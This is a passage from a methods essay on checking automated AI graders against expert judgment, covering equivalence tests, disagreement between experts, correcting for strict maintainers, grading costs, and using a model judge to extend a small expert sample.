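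Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, used both an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test. AI judges with different simulated personalities and 43 people talked to a chatbot and rated it from 0 to 1. The judges' ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.188, while people's ratings differed from each other's by 0.201. The significance test found no significant difference between these two figures, which alone is weak evidence that they are equivalent. The equivalence test gave stronger evidence, because the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.038 to 0.012, inside the chosen margin of 0.05.

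That result indicates that judges disagree with people about as much as people disagree with each other. It doesn't rule out bias, because the calculation ignores which rating was higher. The people were also recruited from an online platform and weren't experts in evaluating chatbots. To detect distortion, researchers should apply the equivalence test to the signed gap between the ratings.

Showing that a gap is small takes more data than measuring a large one. If the true gap is zero but the grader and the experts disagree on 26% of cases, a study needs about 900 cases for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With 10% disagreement, it needs about 340.

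### When experts disagree, have tastes or miss errors

A skeptic could object that expert judgment is too unreliable to serve as the standard. In GDPval, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. The highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by 6.47 points on average.

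With differences that large, one expert's mark doesn't reliably show how good an exam is. But if the experts are a fair sample of their profession, the average over many experts and many exams can still show that an automated grader is too lenient. The gap between the grader's average and theirs then measures how far the grader is from a typical expert, but not necessarily how far it is from the correct mark. The distance from a typical expert is what matters to someone whose work needs an expert's approval.

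Taste is harder to deal with, and whether to adjust for it depends on the question. METR's adjustment for strict maintainers applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the experts. It sets their sensitivity to 68%, the share of human patches they accepted, and their specificity to 1. This assumes that all the human patches were good enough, that experts are as strict with good AI work as with good human work, and that they never accept bad work. If the experts accepted 5% of bad work, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 46% instead of 50%.

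Dividing by the baseline makes sense for comparing AI work with human work that has already proved acceptable, or when experts are stricter in a study than in their jobs. The undivided figure is the right one for estimating how much of the work these experts would accept as it stands, since a contributor whose patch a maintainer rejects as a matter of taste still has to rewrite it. Readers may care about either question, so researchers should publish both figures along with the uncertainty in the baseline.

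Experts also make plain mistakes. Annotators of web agents, for example, marked runs as successes that a later reviewer found to be failures. When an objective check directly settles a question of fact, it should overrule the expert. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement is the intended one, a mathematician's doubts about a step no longer matter. If a screenshot shows that the agent ordered the wrong product, the run should count as a failure even if an expert thought it went well.

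The underlying evidence should decide such cases, because the automated verdict may be wrong. Many of FrontierMath's answer keys were wrong, even though grading against them required no subjective judgment. Experts therefore need to be able to challenge the automated check. Researchers should also apply any factual correction to both passes and failures, so that they don't repeat the error of reviewing only one side.

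### Costs and the use of model judges

Experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 11 minutes per run, so two experts grading 340 runs each would need about 125 hours in total. Reviewing professional work takes much longer. At GDPval's estimate of 109 minutes per product, the same design would take more than 1,200 hours. Each additional system would need its own sample.

Pilot studies suggest that a limited budget is better spent on a few experts than on many non-experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with small groups of non-experts, using experts' marks as the standard. On student essays, the judge's average error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology answers, its advantage over three research assistants was not statistically significant. The judge needed less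 than a thousandth of the time and money that the non-experts did. These studies measured the size of the errors but not their direction.

A model judge can then extend the experts' sample, and it helps most when it rarely disagrees with them. Suppose a system's true success rate is 50% and the judge disagrees with the experts on 10% of runs, equally in both directions. Experts working alone would have to grade about 384 runs to estimate the success rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the judge scores thousands of runs, the experts need to grade only a random subsample of about 154. The researchers then correct the judge's average score by adding the average difference between the expert and judge scores (expert minus judge) on that subsample.

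The saving applies to further runs by the same system on the same kind of task. Experts have to grade a new sample for each new model, because a judge tuned on earlier models can overrate newer ones, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did.
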